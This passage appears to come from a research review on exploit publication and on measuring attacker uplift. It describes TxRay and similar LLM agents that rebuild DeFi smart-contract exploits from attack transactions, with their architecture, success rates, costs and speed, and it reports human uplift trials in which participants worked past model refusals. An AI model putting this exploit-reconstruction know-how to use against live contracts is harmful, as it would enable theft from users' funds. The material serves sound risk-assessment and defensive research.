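This is a problem for the 2011 paper, because its claim about untrained attackers, if true, would be a strong reason not to release AEG. Critics answered that the tool gave attackers no such ability. Aitel, reviewing the paper on the same mailing list, compared its targets to dodos and wrote that a claim to have changed attackers' capabilities needed "something other than just optimism". Aitel sold security products and admitted to having courted the media too, but his objection is sound, and Heelan raised much the same one. If the critics were right,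 releasing AEG would have carried little risk but also given defenders little they lacked.

### Exploit publication and attack rates

The figures circulating in 2008 mostly counted exploits rather than attacks. Microsoft reported that 32.2 per cent of the known vulnerabilities in the products it analysed had public exploit code in 2007, compared with 32.7 per cent in 2006. The share was lower for newer products, at 11.1 per cent for Office 2007 compared with 52.4 per cent for Office 2000. An IBM report covered by 6abc found that exploits for web browsers were available within a day of the flaw's discovery in 94 per cent of cases. Neither set of figures measures the effects of publishing exploits.

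*Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) uses honeypots, decoy computers that record attempted break-ins, to compare attacks on flaws that were still secret, flaws that were public but unpatched and flaws that had a patch. On average, flaws with a patch drew the most attacks. Once the researchers allowed for the passage of time, they found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks on it, but patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike that then faded. This fits the 2008 argument that a patch gives attackers useful information.

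Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records of files downloaded to 11 million computers to identify 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. eWeek's *Cyber-Attackers Speeding Up Exploits of Known Software Flaws* describes the same pattern in individual cases from 2014. Two weeks after disclosing a flaw in Drupal, a system for running websites, its security team warned that unpatched sites should assume attackers had already broken in. But disclosure usually brings a description, a patch and often an exploit within a short time, and these observations cannot separate their effects.

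Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, came closer to the question. They used alerts from companies' intrusion detection systems to compare flaws disclosed in full at once with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change. The main effect was on timing, which supports the worry about a head start more than the claim that publication creates attacks that would not otherwise have happened. However, the study compared disclosure policies and did not compare flaws with and without exploit code.

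In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020) examined about 76,000 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018. Around 13 per cent had public exploit code, and between 5 and 6 per cent were attacked. Only about half of the attacked vulnerabilities had public code, so attackers often manage without it. These figures imply that attackers exploited roughly one in five of the vulnerabilities with public code and about one in thirty of the others.

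That gap is too large to ignore, but it does not show that the code caused the attacks, because attackers and exploit writers are both drawn to serious flaws in popular software. Attacks that use public code are also easier to detect, since security companies can write signatures from it, so the data probably undercount attacks that use private exploits. None of the four studies covers the release of an exploit generator, which could affect many flaws at once.

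### Partial release

Publishing a method without the tool, as in the 2008 paper, mainly keeps the capability from people who could not rebuild the tool. It does little to stop a well-funded attacker with good engineers. It also excludes defenders who lack such engineers, and other researchers need months of work to check the results.

Delaying publication addresses the head start instead. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, adopted a policy in 2021 that gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team generally waits 30 days after the patch before publishing the technical details. The protection this gives depends on how quickly people install patches. At the 2004 rates, more than half of the machines on the internet would have been patched within 30 days, but fewer than half of those on internal networks. Attackers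 who can work from the patch don't need the published details, so a delay holds back less skilled attackers for longer.

Vetted access means giving the material only to people the publisher has checked. Microsoft's Active Protections Program, set up in 2008, gives security companies details of flaws before the patches come out so that they can prepare signatures. This would have met the complaint about Blaster, but any recipient may leak the material. In March 2012 exploit code for a flaw in Windows' Remote Desktop appeared online within days of the patch, and Microsoft found that it matched material shared through the programme. Microsoft later expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

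Of these choices, vetted access best suits defenders who use exploits to write signatures, and delayed release best suits outside researchers who want to check the work, since they can usually wait. Neither does much to help a small organisation that is outside any vetted programme and slow to patch.

### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments have also tried to limit who receives such tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 states, coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civil and military uses. In December 2013 its members added "intrusion software", largely because companies had been selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The term covers software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, if it also extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. Making a program run outside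 instructions is close to the 2011 AEG paper's definition of an exploit.

The rules controlled systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. An exploit generator was therefore more clearly within their scope than a single exploit. The rules exempted software and technology already in the public domain.

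*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) argued that the definition described ordinary engineering, because debuggers, security products and tools that patch a running program also change the path a program follows. The dispute grew in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the controls. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences, because its staff discussed flaws with colleagues and vendors in many countries.

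The public domain exemption made this worse, because a researcher could publish an exploit without a licence but might need one to send the same technical details privately to a foreign vendor. Such controls discourage coordinated disclosure and vetted access, and make full publication the easiest legal option. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls on technology, but kept the controls on software specially designed to generate intrusion software.

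### GitHub's rules on exploit code

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft patched several flaws in its Exchange email server that attackers were already using. About a week later the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft. GitHub removed it within hours because attacks were under way. Critics pointed out that a patch was available and that GitHub hosted many exploits for other companies' products. They suspected that Microsoft's ownership had influenced the decision. Others defended the removal because tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched.

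GitHub published draft rules in April, asked for comments and adopted a revised version in June. The new rules explicitly allow research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, including material that attackers could also use. They forbid using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as data loss or denial of service. Where abuse is very widespread, GitHub may restrict content to disrupt an attack that is using the site to distribute that exploit or malware. It would usually require people to log in to see the content and would remove it only as a last resort. The owner can appeal either restriction.

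GitHub's test is therefore how attackers are using the site, not whether the code works or how many systems remain unpatched. Under that wording, the Exchange proof of concept would probably have stayed up unless attackers were fetching it directly from GitHub. The rules protect research more clearly than GitHub's decision in March did, but they don't stop an attacker from copying the code and running it elsewhere.

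## Rebuilding an exploit from a seed transaction

The arguments about releasing exploits mostly assumed that an attacker without a released exploit would have to work from a patch or an advisory. On a blockchain, an attacker can also work from the public record of somebody else's attack. A seed transaction is a transaction from such an attack, given to an agent as its starting evidence. TxRay, an agent that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, tries to explain the attack and write its own working exploit from as little as one seed transaction. How much this adds to an attacker's abilities depends on how much of the exploit was already in the transaction.

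### Replay, reproduction, imitation and discovery

A replay reuses the attacker's contracts and values. A reproduction has to exploit the same flaw and cause the same kind of harm with new accounts and without calling any contract that the attacker deployed. Writing one therefore means rebuilding the attacker's program, which is often public only as compiled code. An imitation is a reproduction that has to be ready while there is still money to take or rescue. Discovery means finding and exploiting a flaw without evidence of an earlier attack, report or fix.

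Replay is hard to separate from reproduction when an exploit uses new accounts and contracts but keeps the attacker's numbers. The attacker may have had to work out how much to borrow or how many times to repeat a step, and an author who copies those numbers skips that work. The exploit still counts as a reproduction because it no longer depends on anything the attacker controls, but it is weaker evidence that its author understood the attack.

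An exploit rebuilt from one attack may come too late to affect that attack but in time to be used in a related one. At 21:34 UTC on 25 January 2026, a security company posted an alert about a theft from SwapNet, a DeFi service, on the Base blockchain. TxRay had a working PoC by 22:33, too late to affect that theft. Another alert, about SwapNet losses on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, followed at 02:52 the next morning. If the contracts on those two chains had the same flaw and still held their funds at 22:33, a thief or a rescuer could have adapted the PoC in time. The alerts do not include the time the money left, so we cannot tell whether this was possible. Copying a single transaction before it takes effect is much harder. TxRay rebuilt all 32 attacks in a comparison with APE and STING, two earlier tools for copying exploits, but it takes many minutes and Ethereum adds a block about every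 12 seconds.

Discovery is difficult to define when a known method works on a new target. *GenDetect* (Cai, Bai et al., 2026) describes an attack on the MINER token on 14 February 2024, in which a mistake in checking balances let the attacker withdraw too much. Attackers were still exploiting nearly identical flaws in 2025. If an agent studied the MINER attack and then found the same mistake in another project's contract, that vulnerability might be unreported, but the agent would already know what to look for. *GenDetect* calls this imitation, even when it happens more than a year later. A test of ability should count it separately, because recognising a known pattern is easier than finding a new one.

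This borderline case may be very common. In the incident records that Cai and colleagues analysed, over 69 per cent of attacks closely resembled earlier ones. Some reused whole contracts with small changes, while others used similar strategies with different values or a different order of calls.

### Attacks that anyone could have carried out

Wang and colleagues limit TxRay to what they call anyone-can-take (ACT) opportunities, which are exploits that any unprivileged participant could carry out using only public information and standard ways of calling contracts. To show that an attack qualifies, TxRay has to describe the chain's state before the attack, the transactions that an ordinary participant could have sent, and a condition that defines success, such as a profit after fees.

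On 4 January 2026, for example, an attacker used a contract whose source code was not public to attack Valinity, a lending service. TxRay examined the compiled code and found no check on who was calling the contract, so anyone could have deployed an equivalent contract and used it in the same way.

The definition excludes attacks that depend on stolen keys, phishing, privileged access to other people's pending transactions, or anything on another chain or outside the blockchain. It also excludes rug pulls, in which a project's own developers take the investors' money. The researchers began with 120 past incidents and removed five rug pulls and the theft from the exchange Bybit. They class the Bybit theft as a supply-chain attack, one made through software or services the victim relies on.

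These exclusions are reasonable for a tool that works from public records, because analysing the chain cannot recover a stolen key. But they leave out some of the largest thefts. In the team's two-month live run, only four of the 24 reported incidents fell outside the definition, yet those four accounted for about 40 per cent of the estimated losses.

### From a transaction hash to a tested exploit

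TxRay consists of six specialised agents and a coordinator that decides which to call next. All of them used OpenAI's gpt-5.1 model in the experiments. Three of the agents explain the attack and the other three rebuild it.

The first agent collects public evidence. It fetches a record of every call the seed transaction made, the changes in balances, the code of the contracts involved and other transactions by the same accounts. If a contract's source is not public, the agent works from the compiled code. The second agent drafts an explanation and requests any missing evidence. The third, called the challenger, compares the draft with the evidence and sends it back if it leaves out a step, contradicts the record or relies on a guess.

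Once the challenger accepts the explanation, the fourth agent turns it into success checks. Some are strict, such as requiring the PoC to break a particular rule of the contract or make its profit in the same token as the real attack. Others, such as those on the size of the profit, allow some tolerance. The fifth agent writes a PoC that runs on a copy of the chain from the time of the attack. The sixth runs the PoC and rejects it if it fails a check or relies on the attacker's accounts, contracts or unexplained numbers.

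On 1 January 2026 CertiK, a security company, posted an alert about PRXVT, a privacy project that paid rewards to people who deposited its tokens. The seed transaction was only one part of the attack. TxRay searched the histories of the accounts involved and found six related transactions, which covered the deposit, several reward claims and the withdrawal. It concluded that a depositor could pass a deposit to a new account without the contract updating its record of rewards already paid, so the same deposit could earn rewards again. One check tested whether an account with no history could claim a reward while the total on deposit stayed the same. The first PoC passed the checks 46 minutes after CertiK's alert.

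Valinity was harder, and took TxRay six rounds of analysis and three attempts at the PoC. The first called the attacker's own contract, so the final agent rejected it. The second used a new contract but failed because the exploit depended on market prices that the attacker had first manipulated. The third recreated those prices and passed, 92 minutes after TxRay received the transaction.

The log of the accepted Valinity PoC records a gain of about 1.9 ETH (Ethereum's currency) for the attacker's account, while the real attack took about 22.1 ETH. The PoC is good evidence of how the flaw worked, but it does not show that TxRay could have taken as much as the real attacker did.

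A more basic limitation is that TxRay derives its checks from its own explanation, so an error in the explanation can carry over into the checks and let a PoC pass for the wrong reason. In the older work on exploit generation, by contrast, researchers fixed the definition of an exploit before their tools ran.

### The test on 114 past attacks

After the exclusions, Wang and colleagues had 114 attacks from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of PoCs for past DeFi incidents. The attacks took place between October 2024 and November 2025. TxRay ran once on each, and two professional blockchain security researchers independently compared its explanations with the known causes.

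TxRay recognised 109 of the attacks as ACT opportunities and explained 105 of them correctly. It produced a working PoC for each of those 105, a success rate of 92.11 per cent across all the attacks. The median time was 29 minutes for the analysis and 11 minutes for the PoC. The median cost was $3.16 for the analysis and $1.25 for the PoC, which the team estimated from OpenAI's prices at the time. No PoC cost more than $9.38. These costs exclude building TxRay and having experts check its output.

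To guard against contamination, the team used only attacks that happened after 30 September 2024, when the model's training data ends, and switched off web search. The model is therefore unlikely to have been trained on accounts of these attacks. It may well have been trained on accounts of older attacks of the same kind, but a real attacker using the model would have the same advantage.

The nine failures had four kinds of cause:

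- In three cases, TxRay blamed ordinary market behaviour or a fee that the contract was meant to charge.
- In two, the seed transaction recorded the taking of the profit or some later effect, and TxRay did not find the earlier transactions that had triggered the flaw.
- In two, it could not fully decode the raw data that the attacker had sent to a contract.
- In the last two, it had enough evidence but misunderstood how the service was supposed to work.

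The attack on Balancer, which had taken specialists nearly three hours to explain, was one of the two failures caused by missing earlier transactions. Public databases often cite only part of an attack. In *TxBench*, Abdelaziz and Ali (2026) checked the 1,850 transactions that two such databases cite and found only 197 in both. For the theft from Euler Finance, a lending service, one database lists a loss of $197 million but only one transaction, which took $8.7 million. The other lists six transactions, which together took $198.1 million. The first database extends DeFiHackLabs, the collection that supplied TxRay's test.

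A seed also tells the agent that an attack probably happened, which is not always obvious from the record. Abdelaziz and Ali gave four lightweight language models the records of 193 transactions, with names and addresses disguised, and asked whether each was an attack. The best model caught 43 per cent of all the attacks and 51 per cent of those that exploited a contract flaw. A stronger model with tools would probably do better, but TxRay's two main tests did not measure detection, because they started from transactions that somebody else had already flagged.

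### How much the agent copied

Wang and colleagues built a separate evaluator to test whether the PoCs were more than replays. Its three agents inspect and run each PoC, then settle their disagreements. The researchers ran it on TxRay's 105 PoCs and on the DeFiHackLabs PoCs for the same attacks. Two of them checked 20 incidents by hand and agreed with the evaluator on all 20.

| What the PoC does | TxRay (of 105) | DeFiHackLabs (of 105) |
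|---|---|---|
| Avoids the attacker's contracts | 104 | 102 |
| Avoids the attacker's addresses | 103 | 77 |
| Avoids values specific to the attack | 53 | 14 |
| Tests explicitly whether the attack succeeded | 105 | 3 |

On the first two measures, nearly all of TxRay's PoCs are reproductions. TxRay did less well on the third, because 52 of the 105 PoCs still contained values such as amounts, parameters and blocks of data that the attacker designed. TxRay's final agent was supposed to reject PoCs for this, and it was one of the two most common reasons for a rejection. Either that agent missed many cases or it applied a looser standard than the evaluator.

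Some copied values matter more than others. Copying the attacker's deposit amount saves little effort if almost any amount would have worked, but it supplies much of the exploit if the attack works only with one carefully calculated amount. The evaluator gives both cases the same mark, so the count of 52 does not show how many of the PoCs depended on a copied value that the agent could not have worked out.

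The 53 PoCs that passed this check still relied on the seed transaction, which reveals the vulnerable contract, the functions the attacker called, their order and the profit to expect. An agent that calculates its own amounts still avoids most of the search that the original attacker had to do. The test therefore shows that TxRay can turn one recorded attack into a program that works independently of the attacker, but does not measure whether TxRay could have found the attack.

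The comparison with DeFiHackLabs is weak evidence of human ability. The collection's contributors wanted to document incidents, and a PoC containing the attacker's numbers is enough for that. Only three of their 105 PoCs contained an explicit test of success, which suggests that they followed different conventions from TxRay. In a fairer comparison, skilled people would rebuild the attacks under TxRay's rules, with their times recorded.

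### Two months of new attacks

From 1 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, the team ran TxRay on attacks soon after they became public. A monitoring program followed security companies and analysts on the social network X and picked out posts about incidents. It gave TxRay only the transaction hashes and the chain's name, so TxRay could not take an explanation from the post. TxRay ran once on each of 24 incidents. It correctly rejected the four that were not ACT opportunities, and it explained and rebuilt 17 of the other 20.

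TxRay succeeded on 17 of the 20 eligible incidents, but those 17 account for only about 57 per cent of the estimated losses, mainly because it explained the largest one incorrectly, a $26.4 million attack on Truebit.

Wang and colleagues report that TxRay took a median of 40 minutes to produce an explanation and 59 minutes to produce a PoC. They measure both from when TxRay received the transaction, usually about four minutes after the first public post. Among the 17 successes, the time for a single incident ranged from 26 to 105 minutes.

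The team also compared TxRay's speed with that of human analysts. In 15 of the eligible incidents, the first post had not explained the cause, and in 13 of these an expert later gave a correct explanation in the replies. TxRay finished its analysis before the expert replied in ten cases, and was right in eight of them. Experts were faster in the other three, by at most 15 minutes. This is good evidence that TxRay can produce a useful explanation before the public would otherwise get one, but weaker evidence that it works faster than experts, because an analyst may understand an attack long before posting about it, or may not be working on it at all.

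Truebit and a smaller incident, Dragun69, show how the success checks can mislead. TxRay completed a PoC for each, in 35 and 46 minutes, but the reviewers judged both explanations wrong, and the researchers counted neither as a success. A user without an expert reviewer would have received a finished report and PoC with no obvious sign that the stated cause was wrong. A defender might then have repaired the wrong part of the contract. The wrong explanation would matter less to an attacker if the PoC made money.

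The team ran two simpler versions on the same incidents, each using a single agent with the same tools. The more basic one received the definition of an ACT opportunity and a description of the required output, and it produced 5 correct PoCs. The other also received condensed versions of the specialists' instructions and had to write the same intermediate documents. It explained 11 attacks correctly and produced 10 correct PoCs, compared with 17 for the full version.

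Each version ran only once per incident, so chance may explain part of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the full version solved every incident that either simpler version solved. The separate agents and repeated checks may also have used more computation, and the comparison does not separate that effect from the benefit of a better design. In either case, anyone who tested only the basic agent would have seriously underestimated what the same tools could do.

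### TracExp and other approaches

TracExp, a system from January 2026, starts from the same kind of evidence but is designed only to turn a recorded attack into readable, working code, not to produce a separately checked account of the cause. It replays the transaction, records each instruction and separates the attacker's code from everything else. A conventional program then translates that code into a simplified form, using the values recorded during the attack. A language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, writes the PoC from this translation and corrects it when it fails.

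TracExp's developers tested it on 321 attacks that took place on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain between January 2024 and July 2025. They report that it produced code for 93 per cent of the attacks, and that about 59 per cent of the code that compiled was "directly verifiable", meaning that it reproduced the attacker's gain. TracExp therefore reproduced 164 of the 321 attacks, or 51 per cent. The average cost was seven cents and the average time just over four minutes, both far below TxRay's figures.

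TxRay's 92 per cent and TracExp's 51 per cent cannot be compared fairly, because the attacks, models and success checks all differed. The choice of attacks alone can change the result greatly. TracExp reproduced 79 per cent of another set of 38 attacks, which were simpler on average.

TracExp is closer to replay, since it reconstructs the code by following the one path the attacker took and using the attacker's values. This also explains its most common failure after the code compiled. In about a fifth of all 321 attacks, the PoC failed because the attacker had set up the attack in earlier transactions that were missing from TracExp's input. TxRay searches for such transactions, but it did not find them in the Balancer attack.

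TracExp's developers had found no PoC in DeFiHackLabs for 145 of the 321 attacks, and they report that it did about as well on these as on the rest, so it is unlikely that the model was mainly recalling published code. They also submitted 33 of the new PoCs anonymously to a DeFiHackLabs contest, and these made up 38 per cent of the community's contributions in August 2025. TxRay's comparison used DeFiHackLabs PoCs for attacks from October 2024 onwards, so some of that supposedly human-made baseline may have come from TracExp.

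Later work in 2026 has mostly changed the starting evidence or narrowed the task. ReSect, a tool by Liu, Xi and Pattabiraman (2026), analyses confirmed attack transactions but covers only reentrancy, in which an attacker calls back into a contract before it has finished an earlier operation. *CyberChainBench* (2026) also tests whether agents can rebuild past attacks, but gives them the address of the vulnerable contract and a hint about which function to examine. It scores a PoC by its profit as a share of a reference profit, so a PoC that recovered only a small part of the original gain, as TxRay's did for Valinity, would score low.

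*EvoPoC* (2026) assumes an attacker who can read deployed code, past transactions and public disclosures. Depending on which of these a system used, its exploit could be a reproduction, a known method applied to a new target, or a discovery. Other tests give the agent no attack transaction. For example, a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* tested a general coding agent on 20 past cases of price manipulation.

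## What uplift means and what to compare it with

TxRay rebuilt 92 per cent of the attacks in its main test, but to work out how much it would add to an attacker's abilities, we also need to know how often the same attacker would succeed without it. Heelan made much the same objection to AEG in 2011. Evaluators of language models have since defined this gain, and a few have tried to measure it.

### Success with and without the agent

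For a given actor and task, uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the agent) − P(success with the best alternative)

Both probabilities are for the same person or group, with the same time and money. Suppose a novice with public exploits and a search engine would succeed at some task 5 per cent of the time, and an agent raises this to 60 per cent. The novice's uplift is 55 percentage points. An expert who goes from 85 to 90 per cent with the same agent gains five points. A benchmark that runs the agent by itself might give a success rate of 60 per cent. That figure would greatly overstate the expert's uplift, and would equal the novice's only if the novice never succeeded without the agent.

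The best alternative is whatever the actor would otherwise use, such as a public exploit, an older tool, a hired specialist or an earlier language model. Risk analysts call the increase in expected harm over that alternative "marginal risk". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates it by comparing a world in which attackers make full use of AI with one in which AI gives them no significant help. That baseline is suitable for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed cybercrime. A company deciding whether to release a new model needs a higher baseline, because attackers can already use existing models, including open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the leading open-weight models on cyber tasks, and its results help to show how high that baseline should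 be.

Murray and colleagues also express uplift as a ratio, dividing the probability of success with AI by the probability without it. When the probabilities are small, a ratio reported without its baseline can make a negligible change look alarming. A rise from 1 to 4 per cent gives a ratio of 4 but only three extra successes per hundred attempts, while a rise from 50 to 80 per cent gives a ratio of 1.6 and 30 extra successes.

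Neither version captures everything that an agent offers a skilled attacker. Three other measures use the same comparison: how much time the agent saves for a given result, how much money it saves, and how far it lowers the skill required. A criminal group with good exploit writers may succeed no more often with an agent, but if a job that took a day now takes an hour, the same staff can attack many more targets. Saving time is irrelevant to a novice who could not do the job at all, so the drop in required skill matters most to them.

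### Thirty-two past attacks

Wang and colleagues compared TxRay with two older tools that copy exploits automatically. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (2023) describes APE, which looks for profitable transactions still waiting to enter the blockchain. APE runs one on a local copy of the blockchain, identifies the code that stops a simple copy of the transaction from working, substitutes its own contracts and checks that the result makes a profit. *Your Exploit is Mine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes STING, which is designed to defend against attacks by copying them first. STING also looks for clues that a contract belongs to the attacker, such as its age and whether its source code is public.

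The comparison covered 32 attacks on Ethereum between August 2021 and July 2022, all from the DeFiHackLabs collection. TxRay produced a working proof of concept for each, and STING covered 27. APE covered 10 out of 29, as its published results left out the three attacks with the smallest losses. The table adds two baselines based on the circumstances of the test.

| Best alternative | Alternative covers | TxRay covers | Gain (percentage points) |
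|---|---|---|---|
| APE | 10 of 29 | 29 of 29 | 65.5 |
| STING | 27 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 15.6 |
| PoCs already in DeFiHackLabs | 32 of 32, if all still run | 32 of 32 | 0 |
| STING, with about 12 seconds to act | At most 27 of 32 | 0 of 32 | As low as −84.4 |

STING covered every attack that APE did, so for someone with both tools the relevant gain is 15.6 points. But neither team had released its code, so most people's best alternative would have been something else. Anyone who wants to rebuild one of these attacks today can download a PoC, so the gain in the third row is zero. On the day of the attack no PoC existed, and an outsider would have had to analyse the transaction by hand. Nobody measured how often outsiders could have done that. The older tools' results also depend on the baseline. In their own test, Zhang and colleagues found that STING countered 54 of 62 exploits, while a general-purpose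 copying defence countered 12.

TxRay's gain over STING is 16 points by number of attacks but 77 by value, because the five attacks that only TxRay covered account for about $1.45 billion of the $1.88 billion lost in all 32. An attacker with stolen validator keys took $624 million of that $1.45 billion from the Ronin Network. Wang and colleagues excluded a similar key theft, from Harmony, because an outsider could not have carried it out, and by the same reasoning they should probably have excluded Ronin. Without Ronin, the gain by value would be about 66 points.

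All 32 attacks also happened before the model's training data ended in September 2024, so the model may have learned from published explanations of them. The team did not have the older tools' code and could not run them on later attacks, so they read the model's recorded reasoning instead and concluded that it had worked from evidence on the blockchain. This makes simple recall less likely, but a remembered account may still have helped the model decide where to look.

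The last row of the table concerns speed. Anyone trying to take or rescue the money from an attack in progress must have a copy of the attack ready before the original transaction takes effect. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* puts this window at typically a few seconds. TxRay is far too slow even for Ethereum's 12-second interval between blocks, so it would miss all 32 attacks. If STING were fast enough in all 27 cases it covered, replacing it with TxRay would reduce the chance of success from 84 per cent to zero.

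Slides for *Your Exploit is Mine* include a rescue of this kind from 2022, in which the security company BlockSec saved about $3.8 million. Wang and colleagues accept that TxRay could not front-run an attack unless it became much faster or something delayed the attacker's transaction. TxRay's wider coverage is useful for slower tasks, such as protecting or robbing similar contracts later the same day.

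### The lead over public experts

Wang and colleagues report that, in the live run on new attacks, TxRay explained the cause a median of 192 minutes before a public expert did. This figure measures time saved in explaining an attack, not in producing an exploit. It covers only the eight incidents in which TxRay was both first and right, where its lead ranged from 57 minutes to more than two days. The two middle values are 145 and 192 minutes, so the median by the usual method is about 169. Including the three attacks that experts explained first lowers the median lead to 125 minutes.

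Such a lead would most help operators of similar contracts who have no specialists and would otherwise wait for someone to post an explanation. It comes too late for the first victim, because TxRay starts from a completed transaction. A security company with its own analysts may gain little from it.

A thief looking for similar contracts needs a working exploit more than an explanation. In the attack on AiPay, TxRay finished its explanation 57 minutes before the public expert but took another 51 minutes to produce a PoC, which cut its lead to six minutes. The benefit to defenders also depends on what they can do with the warning. An hour may be enough to save a contract that its operators can pause. If nobody can pause or change the contract, defenders may have to rely on a rescue, and an attacker with the same tool would have just as much time to act.

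### Trials with people

Measuring uplift directly requires comparing people who attempt the same tasks with and without AI. AISI commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to run such a trial from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 157 participants challenges in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

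The participants tried to complete three attack chains. On the easiest, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by five for people with a technical background. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant. With fewer than 80 people in each half of the trial, and fewer still at each skill level, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

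The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it helped them throughout the attack. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. These figures also cover only the people who finished, and AI access may have affected who did.

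Half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards in place. Murray and colleagues assume instead that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous abilities. Either assumption can be right, depending on the actor. A casual novice may give up after a refusal, while an organised group may have the resources to modify and run an open-weight model.

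RAND's next report suggests that the first is out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands by itself. They tested it with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had struggled with the harder ones for up to eight hours, even with a chatbot. The researchers gave Claude Code simple instructions with no meaningful cyber knowledge and intervened only when processes stopped responding.

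If a novice could get the same results, uplift on the harder challenges would be close to 100 percentage points, since hardly anyone had completed them before. Sperisen and colleagues ran the agent themselves and recruited no novices. The 2011 AEG paper's claim about untrained attackers was weakened by the same omission, but it seems to matter much less here because the user had to do little beyond installing the program and describing the task. The costs need some caution because, in at least one case, a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target system.

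The two RAND reports came out less than a month apart, but the first tested models from 2025 and the second tested those available in April 2026. AISI estimates how quickly models are improving from the length of the cyber tasks they can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI calculated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models then exceeded that trend. The first RAND trial was published more than eight months after it began, long enough at that rate for the length to more than triple.

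Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training and competition company, held a 72-hour hacking contest in November 2025 with 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. Its analysis covered 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports sizeable gains for experienced teams but weaker outcomes for less skilled ones, whereas RAND estimated that novices gained more. The contest had many more participants than RAND's study, but teams registered either with or without agents, so those using agents may have differed in other ways. RAND's random assignment makes its comparison fairer, although its estimates are imprecise.

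A person who can ignore an agent should never do worse with it than without it, so a negative result usually means that the user trusted the agent too much or spent too long managing it. This is a reason to test people and agents together. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study from another field, has a useful design for this, comparing experts, novices without AI, novices with AI and models working alone. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without.

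Those were tasks at a computer. In a laboratory trial with 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found that 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of a group with only the internet. The difference was not significant. Cyberattacks involve no laboratory work, so tests on a computer should be a better guide to them, but most still leave out part of the real task. Sperisen and colleagues note that their challenges had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond.

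Defenders can gain from the same models. Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied 58 people who checked emails for phishing or network records for intrusions. With a language model's help, they raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. The study is too small to show whether defenders gain as much as attackers, but an attacker's uplift may be larger against a defender without AI than against one with it.

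### Frameworks for a whole attack

Building the exploit is only one step in most attacks. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, treat uplift mainly as a fall in the attacker's costs across all the steps. The Google DeepMind team drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical kinds of attack. For each, the researchers looked for bottlenecks, the steps that demand the most time, effort or knowledge. They proposed testing AI on those steps and measuring four things:

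- how long the task takes, compared with a person or with tools that do not use AI
- how often the AI succeeds
- how much expertise the user still needs
- whether the AI can repeat the task against many targets

The researchers wanted to combine these into one score for the change in an attack's cost. A high success rate on a step that attackers already find easy would add little to the score. Exploit generators should be assessed the same way, and the result will vary by actor. Writing the exploit may be the bottleneck for a novice, while an established criminal group may have more trouble getting the money out.

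Murray and colleagues estimate the harm in dollars by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. If each rose by 20 per cent, the expected harm would roughly double, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

In their model the attacker has to complete every step, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. Suppose an attack has two uncertain steps, building the exploit, which succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and escaping with the money, which succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 2 per cent of the time. An agent that raises the first figure to 90 per cent raises the total only to 9 per cent, so an uplift of 70 percentage points for the exploit gives an uplift of 7 points for the whole attack.

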